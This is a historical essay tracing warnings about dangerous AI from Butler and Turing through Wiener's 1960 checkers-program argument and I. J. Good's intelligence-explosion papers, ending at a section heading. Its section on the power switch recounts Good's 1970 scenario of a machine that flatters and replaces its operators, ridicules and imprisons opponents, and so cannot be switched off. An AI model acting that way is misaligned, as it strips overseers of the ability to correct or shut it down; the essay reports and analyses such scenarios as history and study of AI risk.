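# Warnings about the dangers of AI since 1958, and how they compare with what happened

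## What had been said about dangerous machines before 1958

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as playing games, proving theorems or holding a conversation. For about as long as researchers have worked on it, some of them have warned that success could be dangerous. An early and much-quoted example is the British statistician I. J. Good's lecture on machines that design better machines, which he gave at IBM in December 1958. Good had forerunners, including a novelist and three of the best-known mathematicians of the twentieth century. They did not all have the same danger in mind, and it isn't clear that all of them meant to warn anyone.

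### What the machines could do

Computers in the 1950s filled whole rooms, and nearly all of them belonged to governments, universities and large companies. They mostly did arithmetic. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in their 1955 proposal for a workshop held at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. At the workshop, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw to find proofs in elementary logic. It worked backwards from a theorem towards statements it already had, using rules of thumb to narrow the search. It eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

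Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that played checkers. It looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and adjusted its scoring with experience. In time it played well enough to challenge a respectable amateur.

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957 and 1958, was a trainable network of artificial neurons. In its simplest form, a neuron multiplies each input *xᵢ* (the brightness of a spot in a picture, say) by a weight *wᵢ*, adds up the products, and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold *θ* (Σ *wᵢxᵢ* > *θ*). After a wrong answer, training raises or lowers the weights on the inputs that were active, which makes the right answer more likely next time. In a 1958 demonstration, a perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right by adjusting its weights on examples, without anyone writing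 a rule for left and right.

Each of these systems did one thing. Nobody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, so anyone who warned about it in the 1950s had to reason about hypothetical machines.

### Four terms for the dangers

Most of the terms now used for these dangers date from after the 1950s, but they help to sort out what earlier writers worried about.

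*Present harm* is damage that AI systems in use already do. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that companies had trained social media algorithms to maximize clicks, and that the algorithms had learned to do so by manipulating users and polarizing societies. In the same statement, *AI Regulation* (2023), Russell distinguished such familiar problems from what he called the problem of control, or how people could keep power over entities more powerful than themselves.

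*Long-term risk* usually means danger from AI more capable than today's. One example would be a future system that outperformed whole weapons laboratories and so gave its owners arms that nobody else could match. The term is slightly misleading, because people use it no matter when they expect such a system to arrive.

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions harm them. A small case would be a damaging program that copied itself to new computers faster than its operators could delete it. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which gave English the word "robot", has a clear example, in which robots kill every human except one.

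These overlap, but one can occur without another. A company could lose control of a program, suffer for a week and recover. A small group could also use perfectly obedient machines to make a tyranny permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even though the owners never lost control of the machines.

### Successors, automata and factories

In 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, a New Zealand newspaper printed "Darwin among the Machines", in which the English novelist Samuel Butler treated machines as a species. He observed that people improve their machines daily and keep giving them more power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would be to machines what intellect had been to mankind. The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints his conclusion that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He said only that this would happen "in the course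 of ages". To prevent it, he called for a war to the death in which every machine would be destroyed, without exception.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. He was a satirist, and Darwin's theory was one of his targets. He asked why machines should not come to life by small steps if life had come out of lifeless matter that way. He expanded the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in chapters called "The Book of the Machines", and it reached Alan Turing through that book.

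The machines in Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" cause harm by following their instructions, unlike Čapek's robots, which revolt. They are directed to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. They do this by interfering in every part of human life, and they lobotomize people who resist.

By then newspapers had real computers to write about. In October 1946 Lord Mountbatten announced a "revolution of the mind" in a speech on electronic brains, and some of the press reacted with alarm. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, quotes reports from those years in which "the controlled monster" becomes "the monster in control", humans die out as victims of their own inventions, and workers become "moronic button-pushers". One newspaper found a pilot model of the ACE, a computer Turing had designed, nearly as frightening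 as the atom bomb.

The physicist Douglas Hartree replied in *The Times* in November 1946 that computing machines can do only precisely what they are instructed to do, and that "electronic brain" was a misleading name for them. Turing took up the point in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society the following February. He granted that people had so far used the machines in just that way, as slaves whose every job someone had thought out in detail, but he asked whether this was always necessary. He proposed machines that would learn as a child does, and whose later behaviour nobody would have written out beforehand. Much of the argument about dangerous machines depends on this exchange, because Hartree's reply holds only for a machine whose user understands what it is doing.

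The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann disputed a related assumption, that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as a machine tool does when it cuts parts. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he argued that this holds only below a certain level of complexity. He imagined an automaton with one part that builds whatever a coded description specifies and another that copies the description. Given a description of itself, the automaton builds a second automaton and gives it a copy of the description, so that it can do the same. The description can also specify something more elaborate than the parent. Above the critical level, he said in 1949, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself".

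Von Neumann's idea comes close to the argument Good would make in 1958, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists it as a precursor. But von Neumann was talking about complexity, which need not mean intelligence. He claimed that what he described was possible, but he doesn't mention danger in the passages that the timeline quotes.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, meant to warn people. During the Second World War he had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, a problem that involved feedback, in which a device measures the result of its action and corrects the next one. He named the study of such systems cybernetics. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he wrote that a fast computer could serve as the central nervous system of an automatic factory, with thermometers and photoelectric cells as its senses and motors as its muscles. He added that well before the bombing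 of Nagasaki, it had occurred to him that this was a social force "of unheard-of importance for good and for evil".

Wiener feared mainly economic harm. He argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm by making it compete with machinery, and that the new one was bound to devalue the human brain. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* describes how he developed this argument in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers published in 1950 and heavily revised in 1954. Machines would replace assembly-line workers in automatic factories, and computers would also take over the low-level judgments of clerks and accountants. Unscrupulous owners might grow very rich at the expense of the workers they had laid off and society at large. Wiener wanted unions, managers and officials to plan for this, and he went to meet them himself.

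In the same book, Wiener warned of grave harm to human security if governments let game-playing computers set military strategy. He also thought that some people might use the machines, which were helpless by themselves, "to increase their control over the rest of the race" (quoted in Müller 2022, *The History of Digital Ethics*). And he feared that political leaders might govern by methods as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. None of these dangers, except perhaps the military one, requires a machine that surpasses its makers. In a 1960 article, Wiener went on to discuss machines that outrun their operators' understanding.

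### The dispute over Turing

Turing worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936. In 1951 he gave two talks on BBC radio that later writers have used for opposite purposes.

Alan Turing used *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, mainly to defend calling computers brains. But he also asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they did. Even if they kept control of the machines, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they ought as a species to feel "greatly humbled". He said the pig or the rat might supersede people too, but nobody worried about that because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, calling it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

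Turing's more famous words come from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He asked his listeners to suppose that intelligent machines were possible. He said intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Butler described in *Erewhon*.

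Russell told the senators in 2023 that Turing's passage was a warning and that humanity had ignored it, as if an alien civilization had emailed to announce its arrival and received an out-of-office reply. The line also appears at the start of his speech for the Kavli Prize banquet in Oslo, *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?* *AI Risk & Opportunity* likewise counts Turing among the early sources of the idea that machine intelligence could lead quickly to machine takeover. Reading the passage as a warning explains why it is built as an argument, with a premise, a reason for speed and a conclusion, and why Turing used the word "danger" in the May talk and considered the off switch. It explains less easily why he recommended no precaution in either passage, and why he had ended his best-known paper, the year before, with the hope that machines would compete with people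 in every purely intellectual field.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads the same remarks as mockery. She wrote in 2015 that Turing was following Butler in poking fun at the fear of runaway AI, although she allowed that his humour had "a serious edge". Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, had earlier dismissed the talk of machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". The essay from Oxford University Press argues at more length that Turing was a sane voice amid press hysteria and signalled his irony by citing a satire. This reading explains his remarks about the pig and the rat, and his joke about the intellectuals' jobs. It also fits his habits. When a reporter asked him in 1949 about machines writing sonnets, he answered that another machine would be the best judge of a machine's sonnet.

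Both sides quote Turing selectively. Russell ends his quotation just before the mention of *Erewhon*, which is the best evidence for reading the passage as mockery. The essay from Oxford University Press quotes Turing calling the prospect "remote" but omits the rest of the phrase and the mention of anxiety. It also treats the mention of *Erewhon* as a signal about the passage on the pig and the rat, which comes from the other talk. A writer in Prospect, who doubts whether Turing's words express fear, combines the two talks and dates them to 1950.

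Turing's other writings suggest that he was laughing at people who deny that something can happen because they would dislike it, and was not joking about whether it would happen. In the 1947 lecture he said that the "masters" who program computers might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report he described an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals, thought that intellectual people had more to lose than others, and dismissed the objection as purely emotional. In 1950 he called it the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot. Turing most likely meant the prediction seriously and enjoyed the discomfort it caused, but was not trying to get anyone to take precautions. Russell is right that Turing expected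 machines to overtake us, but the texts don't support calling this a warning.

### Predicting and warning

The quarrel is partly about the difference between three claims: that machines will think, that they will do so by a certain time, and that this is dangerous. Turing repeatedly made the first claim. He gave several answers about timing, but to different questions. In 1950 he expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, a forecast about language and educated opinion. In May 1951 he said that machines cleverer than people would almost certainly come within the next millennium, if they came at all. In 1952 he said it would be at least a hundred years before a computer passed his test, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person.

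A warning claims that machines, or the people who own them, will do harm. It need not claim that machines can think or say when they will. Butler gave no date for his warning, and Wiener's warning about factory work did not depend on thinking machines, since a worker can lose a job to a computer that nobody would call intelligent. In those lectures, von Neumann described a possibility without dating it or calling it dangerous. A forecaster may be right that a machine will be built but wrong about the year, or right about both even if the machine turns out to be harmless.

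## 1958 to 1970: I. J. Good and the self-improving machine

In October 2025 *The Nation*, an American political magazine, traced its own coverage of AI's dangers back to 1958, but the evidence for that year is thin. *A Warning From the Past About the Dangers of AI* (Kreitner, 2025) starts with the Cornell philosopher Max Black's review of von Neumann's posthumous book, *The Computer and the Brain*. Black thought that "artificial brains" might eventually transform our culture, and he regretted that theorists had only a crude grasp of the principles behind them. He named no danger and didn't mention von Neumann's work on nuclear weapons. The magazine's actual warnings date from 1983 and 1985 and concerned military computers.

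A better reason to start in 1958 is that I. J. Good lectured at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December of that year. Good was a statistician with Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service and had broken German ciphers alongside Turing during the war. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat reports that the two men had talked about intelligent machines during the war.

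### The lecture at IBM

IBM issued the printed version, Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), as research report RC-115 on 2 June 1959. In a footnote Good described the paper as "based on" the lecture, so he may have written its famous closing passage in 1959. Much of the text looks older than that, because he called a symposium of November 1958 "recent" and listed an article due out in January 1959 as forthcoming. These details don't date the last page, so it remains uncertain whether the audience at IBM heard the closing passage.

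Most of the lecture was about perceptrons. Good distinguished two ways of making a machine intelligent. Programmers could analyse an intelligent activity, such as playing checkers, and write instructions for it, or engineers could imitate the brain, as Rosenblatt hoped to do. Good thought Rosenblatt's work was worth doing but was unenthusiastic about the results so far. He remarked that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and counted the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions. He guessed that efficient intelligent machines would eventually combine an ordinary computer with partly random networks. The computer would handle the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, and the networks would handle the rest.

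By Good's definition, an organization learns if it uses experience to change its procedure for pursuing an aim in a way that tends to improve the procedure. Its method for making those changes is also a procedure, which Good called a procedure of type II. Improving that method through experience is learning of type II, and further types can follow. Samuel's checkers program, for example, learned in the first sense when it adjusted how it scored positions. It would have learned in the second sense if experience had also led it to make smaller adjustments.

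Good saw that a self-improving machine has to be able to recognize an improvement. He thought an automaton that could detect a better way of classifying its experiences could "reward" itself, and so improve without outside correction. But he knew how to program this detection only in simple cases, such as points that fall into separate clusters. For more general cases he wanted a measure of how simple and convincing a hypothesis is, but no adequate measure existed. He didn't return to this problem when he discussed machines that design machines, although it applies there too, since a designer needs some test of which of two designs is better.

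Good then guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1988. The guess applied only if someone succeeded within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. It was more cautious than the predictions of Simon and Newell, who said in the same year that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. As evidence against his estimate, Good mentioned the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion. In its favour, he expected that within ten years electronic parts might work perhaps a million times as fast as neurons. He also pointed out that natural evolution is wasteful and blind, while engineers can choose what to keep.

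In the closing passage, Good wrote that once engineers had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of say $100,000,000, they could put it to work designing an even better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines and would no longer need to work. This might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem.

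He added that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He didn't say how to do this or how to check whether it had worked. Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" had already imagined that aim going badly wrong.

Lastly, Good thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near "the critical size", by which he seems to have meant the size at which it could design a better one. The term recalls nuclear physics, where a lump of uranium must reach a certain size to sustain a chain reaction, and von Neumann had applied it to automata in 1949. If Good was right, there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that research on simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition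 and give people a chance to adapt. He didn't explain why it would, but presumably he meant that ordinary programs become somewhat useful long before they rival a brain, so people would live with mediocre machine intelligence for some years before they met exceedingly good machines. His only other suggestion for dealing with the danger was to give the machines the right aim.

### Cheap steps and a single oracle

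In 1962 Good published *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he edited, which included his own chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He began with the cliché that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, a shorter form of Hartree's reply to the newspapers. Good thought the cliché was becoming less convincing. One program had found its own proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. He judged some such proofs better than those the programmers would have thought of.

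He also gave a reason to expect the later steps towards a self-improving machine to be cheap. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good therefore argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, but one with the baby Newton's intelligence would cost only a small percentage more than the baby machine. People could educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

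This assumes that the longer evolution took to produce something, the harder engineers will find it to build. Good himself had called evolution wasteful and blind in the lecture, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

This time Good foresaw overpopulation, once the machines had eliminated disease, and unemployment, once they had designed efficient robots. He wrote nothing about extermination. He expected that the machines would have to give political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had caused. He worried that several machines might come into conflict, and thought that sooner or later there should be only one, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves, which he thought was a possible route to world government.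 Good was partly joking, but he assumed that machines built by rival states would not carry on the rivalry.

For what it was worth, he said, his guess for all this was 1978, exactly twenty years after the lecture.

The idea was older than either paper. In a note on the "explosive" development of science, by which he meant development far faster than in any science until then, Good cited his IBM paper and a page in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for 1951. Barrat dates the idea too late, writing that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960 and that the intelligence explosion "was born" two years later.

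### The argument of 1965

Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963, amended it slightly in May 1964, and published it the next year. Most of the paper is about how brains store meanings and recall facts, and how a very large artificial neural network might do the same. The argument about machines that improve machines takes up one paragraph.

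The paper opens with a sentence that sounds like the opposite of a warning: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did little to defend it. Later in the paper, he said that such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve problems created by "microbes and men" as well as those the machines themselves would create. Barrat connects the sentence with the Cold War and with Good's experience of machines that helped defeat Germany. That's plausible, and the first of the talks was in the month of the Cuban missile crisis, but Good didn't give this reason in 1965.

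His argument has six steps, of which he left the fourth unstated:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine even better than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same, and so could each of its successors.
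5. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition in the first step is stricter than the argument requires, because a machine that was excellent at engineering but bad at poetry could still start the process. In the IBM report, Good had required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one, and that version is harder to rebut by pointing out something that machines do badly.

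The proviso in the last step is strange. Good assumed that people would not know how to control the machine and would have to ask it. But a machine that answers honestly is already cooperating, so people can get honest advice only when the worst of the problem has gone away. If the machine isn't docile, people who are much less clever have to judge whether its advice is a trick. Good took the same approach to ethics in a 1982 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints. He said that since philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, one could not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them.

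Later writers often drop the proviso about control. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the paragraph but ends the sentence at "need ever make". *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) does the same, calling Good's formulation "charismatic and compelling" before urging a more practical view. There is no obvious motive for either omission, and MIRI's own work is about how to meet the condition. But the shortened quotation makes Good seem to be simply predicting unlimited invention. In the original, he went straight on to say that it was curious how seldom anyone outside science fiction made the point about control.

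Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, who had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He didn't derive the figure. Like his 1962 claim that only a small percentage separated the baby Newton from other babies, it rests on the belief that more of the same machinery yields much more intelligence.

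He then tried to estimate such a machine's value. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and called that sum a keynes. He thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million keynes, but doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On these figures the money would be well spent even if the chance of success were only one in a billion, because the cost would be a billionth of the machine's value.

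However, Good also said it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. If the machine is as likely to cost the world a million keynes as to bring it a million, the expected gain is zero and the money spent building it is wasted, however likely the project is to succeed. Whether the investment is worthwhile therefore depends on the odds of a good outcome, which he didn't estimate. He did think it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

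### Whether each machine can design a better one

The first three steps are fairly sound. If people design an ultraintelligent machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, then it should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. The fourth step is weak, as is the inference from it to an intelligence explosion.

The gap is easier to see with some notation. Let *d(x)* be the intelligence of the best machine that a designer of intelligence *x* can produce. People have intelligence *h*, so the best machine they can produce has intelligence *u = d(h)*. If *u* is greater than *h*, and more intelligent designers always produce more intelligent machines, then *d(u)* is greater than *d(h)*, which equals *u*. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, so intelligence rises at every step.

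But machines could keep improving forever without getting much better than the first. If the first machine scores 100, the second gains 20 points, the third gains 10, the fourth gains 5, and so on, no machine will ever reach 140. If each machine instead scores a fifth higher than the last, ten improvements multiply the score by about six. That looks more like an explosion, unless each improvement takes twice as long as the one before. In that case, if the first takes a year, all ten take 1,023 years. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink too fast and delays that don't grow too fast, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine guarantees neither. Nor does it guarantee that cleverer designers always produce cleverer machines, which would stop being true at a physical limit.

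Good had considered such limits in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". In that case, people would have to be content with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. These machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the work would seem uninspired beside that of gifted people. The hope of an explosion in the sciences would then rest on specially bred human geniuses. He thought it more likely than not that no ceiling existed, which is a less certain view than the word "unquestionably" in his 1965 paper implies.

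His notes to the chapter contain two reasons for doubt. One was that a brain, real or artificial, might be impossible to organize beyond a certain number of neurons, just as companies and countries can grow too large. This would explain why people are not more intelligent than they are. Good preferred other explanations for the size of the human brain. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a bigger head would make people top-heavy. If he was right, the limits come from human anatomy and wouldn't apply to a machine.

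The other reason came from R. A. Fairthorne, who had told him privately that experiments on small artificial networks might be very misleading about large ones, as small models can mislead engineers about full-sized structures. Fairthorne's point could mean that large networks would do unexpectedly badly or unexpectedly well, so it undermines any confident statement about what doubling the cost would achieve.

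One of the anthology's editors added an objection in brackets at the end of the chapter, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection is sound. Designing intelligent machines might be such a problem, or might become one after the easier improvements had run out. Good expected that designers of the first ultraintelligent machine would have to work by successive approximation, using experiment as well as theory, and even a cleverer designer may have to wait for an experiment to finish.

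None of this shows that the fourth step is false. Nobody in the 1960s had a machine to test it on, and AI companies have only begun in the 2020s to measure how much their systems speed up work on the next ones. Good had far too little evidence to write "unquestionably", though "possibly" would have been fair.

The problem of control arises before the fourth step, though. The first ultraintelligent machine by definition far surpasses everyone, so its makers need it to be docile even if it never designs anything. An explosion would mainly reduce the time they have to notice and correct a mistake. People would also be no better placed if improvement stopped at ten times human ability than if it went on for ever.

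### Why a power switch is not enough

By 1970 Good had moved to the United States and was a professor at what is now Virginia Tech. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and described a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerized international cooperation. He repeated that an ultraintelligent machine might arrive within a few decades, and he wrote about the dangers at more length than before.

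Turing had mentioned in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints Good's explanation of why this might fail. The machine could recommend that its operators be well paid, and that they be older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, leaving nobody to switch it off. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

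In the early stages of this 1970 story, the machine only gives advice, and each piece of advice looks sensible to the people who take it. They still have the switch while they are losing the ability to use it. This makes the argument stronger than one in which the machine must seize control of its own power supply. The argument is weaker in another respect, because the machine is dangerous only if it minds being switched off, and Good didn't say why it would. In 1962 and 1965 he had considered a machine with a similar attachment to its own existence, which refused to design its successor because it didn't want to be replaced. Both times he treated this as a practical obstacle that engineers could get around by letting the machine improve itself instead.

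In another passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, Good said that if the machines took over and people died out, the society of machines might carry on in a complex and interesting way with nobody there to be interested. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, this would be a "zombie world" with a value of zero. He thought many human societies had been worse than that, with a negative value, because most people in them lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. He was comparing the zombie world with the worst of human history, so we can't tell from this how he would have ranked it against a decent future for people.

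Good also proposed an association to study the subject, and hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards". He argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous, for good or ill, that it was not too early to think about them. The association was a more practical proposal than anything in his earlier papers on the subject, but little came of it.

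### Good's change of mind

According to Barrat, Good came to believe that the machines would probably destroy us. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, and his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death. In it Good recalled the opening of the 1965 paper, which he had written during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

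The report is probably accurate, though it rests on one document that one writer has described, and Barrat isn't careful about every detail. He says Good was born in 1915, but organism.earth's *Irving John Good* gives 9 December 1916, and only the later date fits Barrat's own statement that Good died at 92. But he quotes the note at length and says who gave it to him, and Pendleton had remembered a change of mind before she found the document. Virginia Tech's 2005 reissue of the first pages of Good's 1965 paper still has "survival" in the opening sentence, but a reprint normally keeps the author's original words, so this is weak evidence of what he thought by then.

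Good's views changed less than they seem to have. Barrat had thought of him as an optimist, and in the excerpt he doesn't mention that Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in the IBM report of 1959. In 1965 Good had also written that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and in 1970 he had described it imprisoning its opponents. He later changed his mind about how likely the bad outcome was, and his reasons changed too. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines settling their countries' rivalry by joining together, but by 1998 he thought rivalry between countries was the reason nobody would be able to stop.

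## 1959 to 1962: Norbert Wiener's argument and Arthur Samuel's reply

Good expected the danger to come from machines far more intelligent than any person. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that machines much less intelligent than their makers could also cause a disaster. He made the case on 27 December 1959 in a lecture at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal, *Science*, published a version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. On 16 September, *Science* published a rebuttal by Samuel, who drew the opposite conclusion from the same program.

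### How the checkers program learned

Samuel's program chose its moves by scoring the positions they could lead to. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book he finished in August 1963, Wiener explained the scoring with three features: how many squares a player commands, how freely the player's pieces can move, and how many pieces the player has. The program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

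score = *a* × command + *b* × mobility + *c* × pieces

Wiener gave 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as two possible sets of weights for command, mobility and pieces. Suppose move A would put the player two points ahead in command and level in everything else. Move B would put the player one point ahead in command, two in mobility and one in pieces. With the first set of weights, A scores 18 and B scores 21, so the program plays B. With the second, A scores 20 and B scores 18, so it plays A.

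A program that never changes its weights has what Wiener called a rigid personality, and an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can keep using that trick. In Wiener's account, Samuel's program changed its weights by reviewing its past games and moving towards weights that gave high scores to positions from won games and low scores to positions from lost ones. Samuel's own paper, published in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959, describes a somewhat different method. The program compared the score it gave a position with the score it reached by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to narrow the gap. Samuel kept the weight on having more pieces than the opponent large and fixed, so that the scores would stay tied to winning. He chose the aim and listed features that might matter, and the program worked out how much most of them mattered.

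Wiener wrote in his article that after 10 to 20 hours of play, the program was markedly better than Samuel, who had written it. Samuel's figure was eight or ten hours. In the later book, Wiener admitted that Samuel was no checkers expert and that with a little instruction and practice he could beat the program again. But Wiener maintained that no one should belittle the fact that it had won rather consistently for a while.

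### Fast machines and literal wishes

Wiener began the article by disputing the view that nothing can come out of a machine which people have not put into it. Hartree had expressed much the same view to *The Times* in 1946. Wiener thought that people who held it also assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and so they laughed at Butler's prediction that machines might take control. His counterexample was the checkers program, which had beaten Samuel with weights that Samuel had not chosen. Wiener concluded that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that in doing so they "may be both effective and dangerous". He allowed that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built, but said that this might take them years or even generations longer than the machine took to act.

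Wiener overstated the loss of control when he wrote that the learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could end a game whenever he liked, and the worst that could happen was losing at checkers. He could no longer predict the program's moves, which is harmless in a game but becomes a problem when the moves affect something outside it.

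Wiener's next argument was about speed and did not depend on machines being cleverer than people. Over a limited range of tasks, computers already worked faster and more precisely than people. Wiener compared the people in charge of them to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can see it and brake. Criticism of what a machine has done may be useless if it comes long after the machine has finished.

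For the same reason, he thought a way of stopping the machine was not enough. The operators might be willing and able to stop it but not know that they should. This is a simpler failure than that of Good's machine of 1970, which nobody would be in a position to switch off. Wiener compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nerves. Their muscles may be sound, but they can't stand up because they get no information about the position of their limbs. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns before his master comes back and stops it. If the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, Wiener wrote, he might have drowned before he found it.

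The fable also has a broom that does exactly what the boy told it to do. Wiener thought such literal obedience was typical of stories about magic, and his best example was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A retired soldier brings a family a dried paw that grants three wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where the son works tells them that machinery has killed him and that the company is giving them £200 as consolation. The parents wish their son back, and when his ghost knocks at the door, they use the last wish to send it away. The paw grants the first wish as worded, but in a way the father would have ruled out if he had thought of it.

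The industrial version is a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. It keeps making bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example illustrates a badly chosen goal well, because "make as many bottles as possible" leaves out the reason for making them. It is a poor illustration of speed, because the owner had six months in which he could have looked in his warehouse and seen the problem.

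Wiener therefore concluded that if we use a machine that we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition matters because an operator who can watch the work and correct it can begin with a rough statement of what he wants, as people normally do with one another, while one who can't has to get the statement right beforehand.

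Wiener had first made the point about literal wishes at least ten years before the lecture. In 1949 an editor at the *New York Times* asked him for an essay on the machine age, rejected the first draft, and then asked to combine it with the second, which Wiener refused to do. In the surviving draft, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Wiener warns that machines will do what people ask, even if they should have asked for something else. By the time of the lecture, he could also point to a program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it.

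### War, slaves and science

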